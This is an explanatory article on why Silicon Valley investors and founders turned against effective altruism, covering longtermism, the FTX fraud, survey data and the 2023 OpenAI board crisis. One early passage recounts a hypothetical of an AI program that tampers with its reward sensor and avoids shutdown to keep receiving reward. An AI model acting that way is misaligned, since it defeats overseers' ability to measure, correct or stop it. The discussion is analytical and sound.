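# Why Silicon Valley turned against effective altruism: principle, commercial interest or political realignment

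## What did Silicon Valley turn against, and how can motives be told apart?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The term also refers to the network of people, charities and funders who share that aim. EA started among philosophers at Oxford, and during the 2010s it gained donors, employees and admirers in the San Francisco Bay Area's technology industry. After 2022 a number of influential investors and founders began treating it as an opponent, and by September 2026 senior US officials were denouncing it by name. Some observers attribute this change to a fraud, some to a real dispute about artificial intelligence, and others to money or party politics.

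### How a charity movement came to worry about AI

The movement's philosophical root is a 1972 essay in which Peter Singer asked readers to imagine passing a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees they should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that distance makes no difference, so someone in a rich country who could save a stranger's life abroad at small cost has the same duty. In November 2009 Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both at Oxford, launched Giving What We Can with Bernadette Young to act on such arguments. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities. Ord had calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, so a professor who kept living like a student could pay for some 42,000 cures over a lifetime, according to EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*.

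The name came two years later. MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) dates it to 3 December 2011, when seventeen people chose what to call the charity that would house Giving What We Can and a sister project on careers. MacAskill defines EA as two linked projects. The first is working out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, counting everyone's wellbeing equally as a working assumption, and the second is acting on the answer. He deliberately left out any claim about how much a person must give. EA therefore has no creed that members must accept, and a donor can fund an EA charity or share an EA concern without joining anything, which makes it hard to say who belongs.

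In practice, the method means comparing charities by what a dollar buys. The standard example is the insecticide-treated bednet, which protects people from malaria while they sleep. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) puts the average cost of saving a life with bednets at about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 of a life.

They then compared that figure with the benefit of reducing extinction risk. If humanity lasts another million years, with ten billion lives in each century, there will be 10<sup>14</sup> future lives. Spending $100 to lower the probability of extinction by one part in four quadrillion would then save 0.025 of a life in expectation, the same as spending it on bednets. A 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years would make the expected total a hundred times larger, so an even smaller reduction in risk would match the bednets.

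Reasoning of this kind supports longtermism, which some effective altruists hold: the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a leading moral priority. MacAskill (2019), in *'Longtermism'*, distinguishes this view from strong longtermism, which makes the far future the top priority of our time. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the strong version may depend on how one treats tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Critics focus on this point because even a tiny probability, multiplied by a large enough future, could justify almost any sacrifice today.

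An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and longtermist calculations rank such risks as the top priority. AI came to be counted among them partly through the work of people close to EA. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley did early work on the long-term effects of AI, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* notes that a very capable system with the wrong goal would be dangerous even if it weren't conscious and didn't hate anyone. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave the example of a program that learns to maximize a reward signal. It might find that it can tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and might then avoid shutdown for as long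 as possible, because shutdown would end the reward.

Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, was now explaining why Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to EA, would make AI risk a major priority. He judged the cause by how important, neglected and tractable it was. He saw at least a 10% chance that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution would arrive within 20 years. He also expected AI to do mostly good, thought a catastrophic accident unlikely overall, and warned that publicity about the danger could lead to premature regulation. EA's opponents later described the movement quite differently.

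AI safety means research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Karnofsky noted that most of the few organizations working on it in 2016 had connections to EA. The field has since grown, and many who work in it are not effective altruists. EA has also never consisted only of AI safety. In the first survey of the movement, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty, and 54% supported at least one cause related to the far future, AI or existential risk. In 2022, longtermism and existential risk received 34.3% of EA funding, according to the EA Forum, so criticism of EA over AI that year applied to at most about a third of what its donors funded.

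The newer causes were harder to hold to the movement's standards of evidence. GiveWell recommends a charity only on strong evidence that its program works, whereas Open Philanthropy was willing to back projects with a more than 90% chance of failing if the possible benefit was large enough. Quillette's essay, which praises EA's work on poverty, objected that nobody can measure whether money spent on preventing extinction has achieved anything, so nobody can hold the people spending it to account.

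Much of this suited people who had made their money in software. Silicon Valley donors increasingly expected clear data in return for their gifts, as Axios' *Silicon Valley's brand of philanthropy* (2019) described, and EA offered both the data and a ready-made method for using it. EA's ambition also suited them. Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Calculating Philanthropy of Silicon Valley* cites Mark Zuckerberg's hope of curing, preventing or managing all diseases within his child's lifetime as typical of how the industry's donors think. By 2022 EA and the industry were closely tied. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which had by then spent $260 million on risks from advanced AI, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more than the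 present* (2022). Sam Bankman-Fried said he had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in order to give away 99% of the proceeds. MIRI's donors included Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and the foundation of the investor Peter Thiel. Open Philanthropy also reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and *Time* found deep EA ties among the early staff and funders of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, though neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, who run it, has identified as an effective altruist, as Scribner (2026) notes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

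### What changed, and when

"The turn" here means a change in what influential investors and founders said, what they funded and whom they hired. It does not mean a change in everyone's opinion. Plenty of engineers never had a view of EA, and some of its largest donors never left. What influential people said is the easiest of the three to date. In August 2022 Elon Musk could recommend MacAskill's new book on longtermism to his followers as "a close match for my philosophy," a remark that Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says This Upcoming Book Is 'Close Match' For His Philosophy* (2022) treated as book news. The main events after that are these:

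- **November 2022:** FTX went bankrupt, and Bankman-Fried, by then EA's best-known donor, faced accusations of fraud.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days, and press reports blamed directors' EA-inspired fears about safety.
- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the costliest AI models.
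- **November 2024:** Donald Trump won the presidential election with help from the "tech right," the technology investors, founders and commentators who had allied with his Republicans.
- **October 2025:** David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stoking fear in pursuit of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by the firms they govern, often to keep competitors out.
- **September 2026:** Trump called fears about AI a hoax, and the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism."

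The last two events came from government, but the people involved have ties to the industry. Sacks is a venture investor, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who called EA's ideology "dangerous," used to be a senior executive at Uber.

### Five explanations

Some critics argue that EA discredited itself by its conduct. Bankman-Fried cited the movement's aims as his motive for what turned out to be a multibillion-dollar fraud, and a year later the OpenAI board removed a popular chief executive but could not keep him out. A 2024 essay in The New Atlantis listed both episodes among the reasons EA was losing favor in Silicon Valley, and argued that the philosophy gives its followers no principled place to stop. If these critics are right, anyone who had trusted EA had good reason to abandon it, whatever they thought about AI.

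Others say they think EA is wrong about the technology. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the fullest early statement of this view by a major investor in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen 2023). He wrote that AI is math and code that people build, own and control, that it has no goals, and that the idea it will decide to kill humanity is a category error. He also asked what observation could refute the prediction of the "doomers," a hostile label for people who think advanced AI may cause catastrophe. Because he expects AI to raise living standards enormously, he considers spreading it a moral obligation and delay harmful. Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022 and named itself in opposition to EA, want technology and AI developed as fast as possible.

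The commercial explanation comes mostly from the critics' opponents, since few people describe their own view as a defense of their investments. These opponents point out that safety rules would fall on companies that AI investors own, and that discrediting the people behind a bill is easier than answering the bill. They also note how often the critics propose preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state AI laws. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, report a related interest in Washington, where the administration feared that a slowdown would sink a stock market that AI shares had lifted. The critics, in turn, attribute commercial motives to the large AI companies, which they say want costly rules because startups could not afford to comply.

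Party politics is another possible motive. Part of the industry moved right around 2024, and those who moved would say they left a Democratic Party that had become hostile to technology and business. EA was on the side they were leaving. About 70% of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite, and the first EA candidate for Congress ran in a 2022 Democratic primary in Oregon with $11 million of support from a committee that Bankman-Fried had set up. If realignment is the explanation, hostility to EA was part of this broader move to the right.

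The culture-war explanation starts from the language of the attacks. Andreessen likened work on AI "alignment" to the moderation of social media, and warned that a narrow coastal elite wanted to decide what machines may say. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused EA in 2026 of "sanctimonious rhetoric." Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* presents the movement as the last product of a Victorian philosophy of "calculating reformers." People who talk this way generally mean it, and see AI as one part of a wider quarrel over values. Nolan and Forlini describe the language as a tactic to discredit a widespread worry before it leads to legislation, by tying it to a small and easily caricatured group. Either way, the framing could have drawn in people who had no money in AI and had never met an effective altruist.

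### Why an interest does not reveal a motive

An investor in AI startups who opposes a safety bill may be protecting their portfolio. Or they may have bought the portfolio because they already believed AI was safe and useful, in which case the belief produced the financial interest. The two cases look the same to an outsider. The investor may not be able to tell them apart either, because people whose income depends on a conclusion tend to be sincerely persuaded by the arguments for it.

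Evidence favors one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. If, to use invented numbers, a sincere optimist would oppose the bill with probability 0.9 and a purely self-interested investor with probability 0.95, then learning that an investor opposed it multiplies the odds of self-interest over sincere optimism by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, which barely changes them. You also can't predict which side people take from their financial interests. Moskovitz and Tallinn made their fortunes in technology too, and they fund AI safety.

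The same caution applies to safety advocates, who also have a lot of money at stake. Pirate Wires puts the 2025 spending of six EA-aligned grantmakers at $1.25 billion, and expects billions more to flow through the same institutions because Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Andreessen argued that anyone who receives a salary or grant to spread alarm about AI is "probably a Bootlegger." But if pay proves insincerity, venture capitalists who praise AI are insincere too. Andreessen himself granted that questioning motives was not enough and that the arguments had to be answered on their merits.

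His odd vocabulary comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. Reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the late 1970s, Yandle expected businesses to welcome his efforts to get rid of the expensive ones, but some were afraid he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same laws because they shut down legal competitors for a day. A politician who passes the law can please both groups.

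Yandle returned to the model in 1999 in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, arguing that lasting regulation of this kind needs both moral campaigners, who supply a reason that politicians can give in public, and commercial supporters, who supply money. The commercial supporters can be detected from the details of the regulation, because bootleggers will back a ban on Sunday *sales* but never a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, including plants that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups applauded, as did producers of dirty, high-sulfur coal in the eastern United States, because new plants could no longer avoid buying a scrubber by burning clean western coal.

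Andreessen stretched the model when he applied it to AI. Yandle's bootleggers profit from the restriction itself, because it hampers their rivals. That could describe an AI company that lobbies for rules only it can afford. It poorly describes a salaried safety researcher, whose pay is the same whether or not the bill passes, although public alarm may well bring the field more grants. Andreessen also applied the model only to supporters of regulation. In *Bootleggers & Baptists*, Dudley (2018), an economist with long experience in government, found the pattern universal and applied it to deregulation too. A campaign against AI rules can also have Baptists, who believe that people will die if AI is delayed, and bootleggers, who want to avoid compliance costs.

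So it would be a mistake to look for a coalition's single motive. Causes can also work in sequence. The FTX fraud might have changed few minds about AI but still driven away the allies who would have defended EA in 2024, which would have made a commercially motivated attack much easier. When causes interact like this, no one can divide the blame into separate shares.

### What each explanation predicts

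The explanations can still be tested because they imply different things about matters on public record. One test is the order of events. Another is who turned against effective altruism and which parts of it they spared. Someone who objects to fraud has no reason to oppose an honest safety laboratory, and an investor who fears regulation has no reason to oppose bednets. A third is what the critics demanded, since the details can show who would benefit, like the fine print of a regulation in Yandle's account. The hardest test is whether anyone held to the view when it hurt their own interests. Doing so is good evidence of sincerity, but the absence of sacrifice proves little because most sincere beliefs never require any.

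| Explanation | Timing | Who turned | Who was spared | What critics asked for | Cost to the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and governance failure | Hostility starts in November 2022 and jumps in November 2023 | Former donors and partners of either party, those nearest the damage first | Safety groups and EA charities with no part in either affair | Audits, independent boards, distance from EA money | Critics also fault the investors who backed FTX, friends included |
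| Sincere disagreement about technology | Objections appear before any fraud or bill | Long-standing technological optimists, some with no stake in AI | EA's work on malaria and animal welfare | Testable evidence of danger; freedom to build and publish | Some keep the view when it loses them money or allies |
| Commercial threat | Hostility rises as a rule comes close and fades once the rule dies | Companies and investors that the rule would burden | Charities with no AI policy; safety work that adds no costs | Vetoes, exemptions, preemption | None; critics welcome rules that favor them |
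| Political realignment | Each critic's hostility follows that person's move to the right | The tech right, while Democrats with similar AI holdings stay out of it | Safety advocates with Republican ties | The party's wider program, including matters far from AI | Critics follow the party even where its policies hurt their companies |
| Culture-war framing | Hostility spreads after commentators link AI safety to censorship and "woke" politics | People with no money in AI and no contact with EA | Groups that make the same safety claims without left-wing associations | Denunciation of people and ideas, with little interest in a bill's details | None; the attack wins attention and allies |

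Thiel's case shows how much we can infer about motives from timing alone. He gave a keynote at EA gatherings in 2013 and 2014. He has given MIRI nothing since at least 2015 because he disagreed about the likely long-term effects of AI, according to a comment in the online discussion *Did Peter Thiel give "the keynote address at an EA conference"?*. If the comment is right, one prominent backer left over a disagreement some seven years before FTX failed and long before SB 1047 existed. This secondhand account of a single donor is evidence that sincere departures happened, but not of how common they were.

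The motive behind Andreessen's essay is harder to identify. The essay appeared in June 2023, seven months after the FTX bankruptcy and five months before the OpenAI board acted. It mentions Bankman-Fried only in passing, as a former donor to what Andreessen calls the "AI risk" cult. Andreessen told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). The timing fits both an investor who feared for his returns and a believer in AI who thought lawmakers were about to make a mistake.

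## Did the FTX fraud turn the industry against effective altruism?

Sam Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met William MacAskill in 2013. MacAskill persuaded him that he could do the most good by taking a highly paid job in finance and giving the money away, which effective altruists call "earning to give." Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street. In the fall of 2017 he started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Alameda was an EA project from the beginning, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023). The founders planned to donate half the profits, and almost all the early staff were effective altruists. The first money came from two EA donors. Luke Ding invested $6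 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether.

Bankman-Fried opened the FTX exchange in 2019. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, launched in February 2022 and was expected to supply as much as 40% of that year's longtermist grants, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). TIME counted more than $160 million in grants to EA causes in under nine months.

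In November 2022 customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars from FTX at once. FTX couldn't pay them because Alameda had been spending their deposits, and more than $8 billion was gone. The Future Fund's leaders resigned the day before the bankruptcy filing and warned grantees not to expect the money they had been promised. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

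### What EA's leaders had heard

In April 2018, long before FTX collapsed, four Alameda executives tried to remove Sam Bankman-Fried. They accused him of gross negligence and offered to buy him out. In a document reviewed by TIME, they wrote that he misreported numbers and that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." When he refused to leave, the four resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

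Mac Aulay and others took their complaints to MacAskill, to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and to Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who later ran the Future Fund. TIME's sources say these leaders heard that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, resisted ordinary business controls and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. One person complained in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor." Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* had reported part of this within days of the bankruptcy. Bankman-Fried left CEA's board in 2019, and CEA did not answer TIME's questions about why. Three years later, Elon Musk, then buying Twitter, asked MacAskill whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

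The early employees complained about character and bookkeeping. None had proof of a crime, and none claims to have foreseen one. Prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019, after most of the warnings. Many of TIME's sources were anonymous, and some had lost a fight for control of the company. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to give their side while a law firm was conducting an investigation commissioned by CEA's parent organization. The investigation found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. But EA's leaders could have had good reason to distrust Bankman-Fried without knowing of his crime. *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* offers what may be the fairest verdict, that EA's leaders could not have known FTX would collapse but had every incentive to ignore the warnings. Organizations connected to MacAskill, for example, received about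 $33 million from the Future Fund.

### A flaw in the philosophy, or one dishonest man?

Critics who blame EA's ideas usually start with its attitude to risk. Someone who spends money on themselves gets less out of each extra million, so staking a fortune to win a slightly bigger one is foolish. A donor who wants to save lives can do almost as much good with the second billion as with the first, and so has a reason to be risk-neutral, which means judging a gamble only by its average result.

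Bankman-Fried took expected-value reasoning further than most. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the only one, and asked Bankman-Fried whether he would keep playing. He said he would, with some caveats. Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is 22% higher, but the chance that anyone is still alive is 0.51<sup>10</sup>, or about one in 840. Some critics saw FTX as the same kind of bet, made with other people's savings.

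The evidence is mixed on whether Bankman-Fried really reasoned this way. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at the trial that he considered rules against lying and stealing hard to justify on utilitarian grounds. But in messages to a Vox reporter just after the collapse, he described talk of ethics as a game people play to be liked. Moskovitz, EA's largest donor, thought his conduct reflected badly on the movement either way. He wrote that EA had "encouraged Sam's unethical behavior, or provided a convenient rationalization," as Beaty and Gamboa (2022) reported in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles*.

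In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Karnofsky answered "No" to the question of whether fraud could be justified if it raised huge sums for good causes, and said his version of EA was about "being a good citizen." A utilitarian can reach the same answer by weighing the consequences, since fraud harms customers and damages every cause the fraudster supported. It is harder to know whether people who trust their own calculations will weigh those harms honestly when they are the ones receiving the money. MacAskill seems to have changed his mind on this point. He wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that he "was probably wrong" to think harmful misuse of EA ideas was unlikely.

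The 2018 walkout at Alameda is hard to explain if effective altruist philosophy alone caused the fraud. The people who quit were effective altruists too, and they had joined for the same reasons as Bankman-Fried. Whatever EA had taught them about expected value, they recognized bad conduct and gave up well-paid jobs over it.

The complaint about institutions is harder to answer. Bankman-Fried, a major donor, sat on the board of a leading EA charity, and the people best placed to question him depended on his money or hoped to. "If [Bankman-Fried] wasn't super wealthy, nobody would have given him another chance," one person told TIME. The foundation that was meant to give away up to $1 billion in 2022 had about five staff that May, and Beckstead described it to the Associated Press as "a bit shoestring."

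EA's defenders reply that professional investors made the same mistake despite having far better means of avoiding it. Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's most respected venture firms, invested about $214 million in FTX and wrote it all off. Weeks before the collapse, it had published an admiring profile of Bankman-Fried that discussed at length his plan to earn money to give away. Fortune (2022) argued that, outside Bankman-Fried's own circle, arguably nobody deserved more blame than the Silicon Valley investors who had skipped basic due diligence. It is an investor's job to examine a company's books, which isn't expected of a charity receiving a grant.

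That reply is only partly convincing, because nobody has shown that Sequoia received warnings like Mac Aulay's. Still, founders kept taking Sequoia's money after 2022. If being fooled by Bankman-Fried were enough to lose Silicon Valley's trust, Sequoia should have suffered as much as EA did.

### Surveys of everyone except investors

Several surveys tried to measure what the fraud did to EA's reputation. They covered EA members, university students, the American public and some better-educated and better-informed Americans, but none sampled investors or founders. A commenter on the June 2023 summary *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* asked about studying the Bay Area technology scene and was told there were no known plans to.

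The damage was clearest inside the movement. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to EA, asked 1,312 people about FTX, most of whom were already taking its annual survey of the movement. On average, they rated their satisfaction with the EA community 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being at the start of November. Among the 951 who gave both ratings, 43% had become less satisfied, 53% had not changed and 4% had become more satisfied. About 31% had lost substantial trust in EA's leaders or public figures, while 25% said the crisis gave them concerns about EA's principles. Members who cared most about longtermist causes such as AI were less troubled than those who cared most about global poverty.

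These figures may understate the damage to EA. Anyone who left in disgust that November was unlikely to fill in a survey for members a month later, as Rethink Priorities acknowledged. Those who stayed also had to recall their earlier satisfaction, which is easy to misremember after a shock.

Few students mentioned FTX when asked about EA in a campus survey that ran from November 2022 to February 2023. Interviewers asked the 233 respondents who had encountered EA what they thought it meant, and where and when they had first heard of it. Only 13 of them (5.6%) brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried. The first version of the summary said 18, but its author corrected the figure because five of those people had not encountered EA. The questions were also a weak test of opinion, because a student who had heard of EA in a lecture in 2021 and turned against it in 2022 could answer truthfully without mentioning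 FTX.

Rethink Priorities also polled the US public before and after the collapse, and polled the more informed groups in February and March 2023. Few people knew of EA. About 99% of those who did had not mentioned FTX, and their attitudes remained positive and may have improved.

In the same surveys, people who knew about both EA and FTX viewed EA less favorably than people who knew only about EA, by 1.5 standard deviations. If that figure were exact and opinions followed a bell curve, the average person who knew about both would rate EA lower than about 93% of those who knew only about EA. The summary reports large uncertainty around the estimate, and people who follow the news that closely may also have had other reasons to dislike the movement. Still, this result is more relevant to Silicon Valley than the general public's indifference, which is very weak evidence of what technology investors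 thought, because they knew about both in 2023.

Four months later, *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* challenged the reassuring tone of such summaries. It compiled public measures of the movement's activity, instead of asking people how they felt, and found a broad deterioration after the fraud. Evidence about large donors, some of whom come from the technology industry, is only anecdotal. EA fundraisers said most had carried on as before, that a couple of significant ones had become warier of paying for movement-building, and that a few had given more to fill the gap.

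### The year after the collapse

The fraud does not seem to have discredited worry about AI. In spring 2023, a few months after FTX collapsed, technology executives signed two public statements warning that AI could be catastrophic for humanity.

In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn had helped found, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In May the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco issued a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. The center had received $6.5 million from FTX in 2022, according to the bankrupt company's advisers.

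Investors and founders continued to back or recruit from organisations linked to EA after FTX collapsed. Anthropic, the AI lab with the closest ties to EA, raised $450 million in May 2023, while FTX was still a shareholder, and Amazon promised it up to $4 billion more that September. When Musk launched his AI company in July, he made the director of the Center for AI Safety an adviser.

None of this is an endorsement of EA, since an executive could fear AI and still want nothing to do with people linked to Bankman-Fried. Altman seems to have held a similar view. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2023 that he had called EA an "incredibly flawed movement." The fraud may therefore have damaged EA's reputation without discrediting its concerns about AI. Public statements are also a poor guide to private opinion, since an investor could have stopped talking to effective altruists without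 any public record of it.

Marc Andreessen, the loudest critic of the period, had not lost money on FTX. Fortune (2022) explained that his firm, a16z, could not back FTX because it was a large investor in Coinbase, a rival exchange. As the world's biggest crypto investor, a16z still had reason to resent what Bankman-Fried had done to the business. Yet Andreessen's June 2023 essay for the firm barely mentioned Bankman-Fried, and its attack on the "AI risk" cult did not name EA. SiliconANGLE (2023) presented the essay as an answer to people who wanted AI paused.

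In October 2023 Andreessen followed up with a manifesto that listed the ideas he considered enemies of progress. The list included "existential risk," "sustainability," "tech ethics" and "risk management," but not EA. It was a critic of Andreessen who brought up FTX, and who could still use the fraud as an argument against the accelerationists eleven months after the collapse. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) cited Bankman-Fried's trial, then under way, as a demonstration of what happens when a company chases growth and ignores ethics and risk.

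Anger at EA became open after OpenAI's board fired Altman. Fortune (2023) quoted one post as typical of the mood in Silicon Valley that weekend: "Now no one will trust EAs [effective altruists] and Doomers ever again." The writer apparently believed that people had still trusted effective altruists until then, a year after FTX collapsed.

The jury convicted Bankman-Fried only 15 days before Altman was fired. Weeks of testimony had put the fraud back in the news, so some of that November's anger at EA may have been left over from the trial. Even so, the timing makes it hard to believe that FTX turned the industry against EA by itself. Supporters of effective accelerationism had begun mocking EA in the spring and summer of 2022, while Bankman-Fried was still a celebrity. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the donors with the most cause to feel betrayed, also went on funding AI safety.

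The record better supports the more modest claim that the fraud left EA with fewer defenders. It removed a funder that might have supplied two-fifths of longtermist grants. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 38% of members said they had become less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly, which makes the movement easier to attack over other issues.

### From cautionary tale to Anthropic's "godfather"

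Three days after Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023, Fortune (2023) compared the affair with FTX. It called Bankman-Fried's talk of EA "flimflam" that had served to justify robbery, but granted that OpenAI's case was more complicated. *The Altruists* (2026), a German financial-news article, noted that by December 2026 a Netflix series of the same name had brought the fraud to a wider public.

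People with little else in common now use Bankman-Fried as the face of effective altruism (EA). *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation that also ridicules Donald Trump's attacks on EA, appeared beneath a photograph of Bankman-Fried, EA's "fraud-addled poster boy." *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026) also ran with his picture. Scharpf, who founded a social enterprise, complains that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective philanthropy.

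Critics on the right have used the fraud to attack Anthropic. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, claims that much of the company's original funding came from a round that Bankman-Fried led. Strom describes Anthropic's leaders and the nonprofits that favor AI regulation as "a clan" with shared financial interests, and says they are repeating the campaign for crypto regulation that Bankman-Fried, a large donor to Democrats, ran in Washington.

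The financial half of this claim is largely right. In 2022 FTX and Alameda put $500 million into Anthropic, most of a $580 million round, and prosecutors later traced the money to FTX's customers. Amodei has said that Anthropic gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off its board. After the collapse the stake passed to the bankruptcy estate, which sold about two-thirds of it in March 2024 for $884 million and the rest within months for roughly $450 million. The buyers included an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund and Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer. The proceeds, more than $1.3 billion, went toward repaying the people he had defrauded.

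Bankman-Fried paid for a good part of Anthropic's early growth, almost certainly because he shared its founders' worries about AI. That doesn't mean the founders knew where his money came from or copied their views on regulation from him. When Strom called Bankman-Fried the godfather of Anthropic, FTX had owned no part of the company for two years.

The investment had been public knowledge since 2022, but Strom's article appeared on 18 September 2026, the same week Trump began denouncing AI "doomers." According to Futrelle, Trump was reacting to a fall in chip stocks after Amodei spoke of the need to "pace" AI development. Anthropic had also become far more powerful since 2022, which is a fair reason to look harder at who had funded it.

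## Was the OpenAI board crisis a failure of effective altruism?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By Tuesday night he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving. Much of Silicon Valley blamed effective altruism from the first weekend, when almost nobody outside the board knew why it had fired him. Several of the people involved have since testified under oath, so anyone can now compare the accusation with the evidence.

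### A board that owed investors nothing

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power, but the nonprofit's board kept control and could hire or fire the chief executive. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that at least matches people at most kinds of work. The directors had no duty to make money for investors, and OpenAI had warned investors that it might never turn a profit. Microsoft still invested $13 billion, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), and had no seat on the board.

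David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in Elon Musk's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors oversee the managers on behalf of its mission. He said the directors may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing that mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony was fairly ordinary nonprofit law.

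The board once had nine members, but three left in the year before the crisis and were not replaced. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, counts all three as Altman's allies. The remaining six were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A majority required four votes, so without Altman's or Brockman's, the other four directors all had to agree.

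Two of those four had ties to EA. Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, had been at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had served on the British board of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some accounts counted D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, as a third, but the evidence was mostly that he knew the EA donor Dustin Moskovitz. D'Angelo had been Facebook's chief technology officer in its early years and sat on the board of Asana, the software company Moskovitz co-founded. Those connections don't make him an effective altruist. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, named only Toner and McCauley, and said it was unclear whether Sutskever belonged to the movement.

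### Five days in November

The board announced its decision on Friday afternoon. It said a review had found that Altman lacked candor with the directors, and that it therefore "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI." The board gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chair without telling him beforehand, resigned. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning either, and later testified that he was "pretty surprised, to say the least," according to Courthouse News.

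On Saturday Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers draw up papers for a new company that could take in Altman's team. He testified that he didn't want recruiters to hire away the employees one by one, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. McCauley testified that the directors were hearing at the time that Altman and Brockman had been phoning staff to tell them there had been "an evil coup."

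Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, and Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI department. Employees then wrote an open letter calling on the board to resign and bring Altman back. Nearly all of the company's roughly 800 staff signed, according to Good Morning America. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. The directors gave in on Tuesday 21 November.

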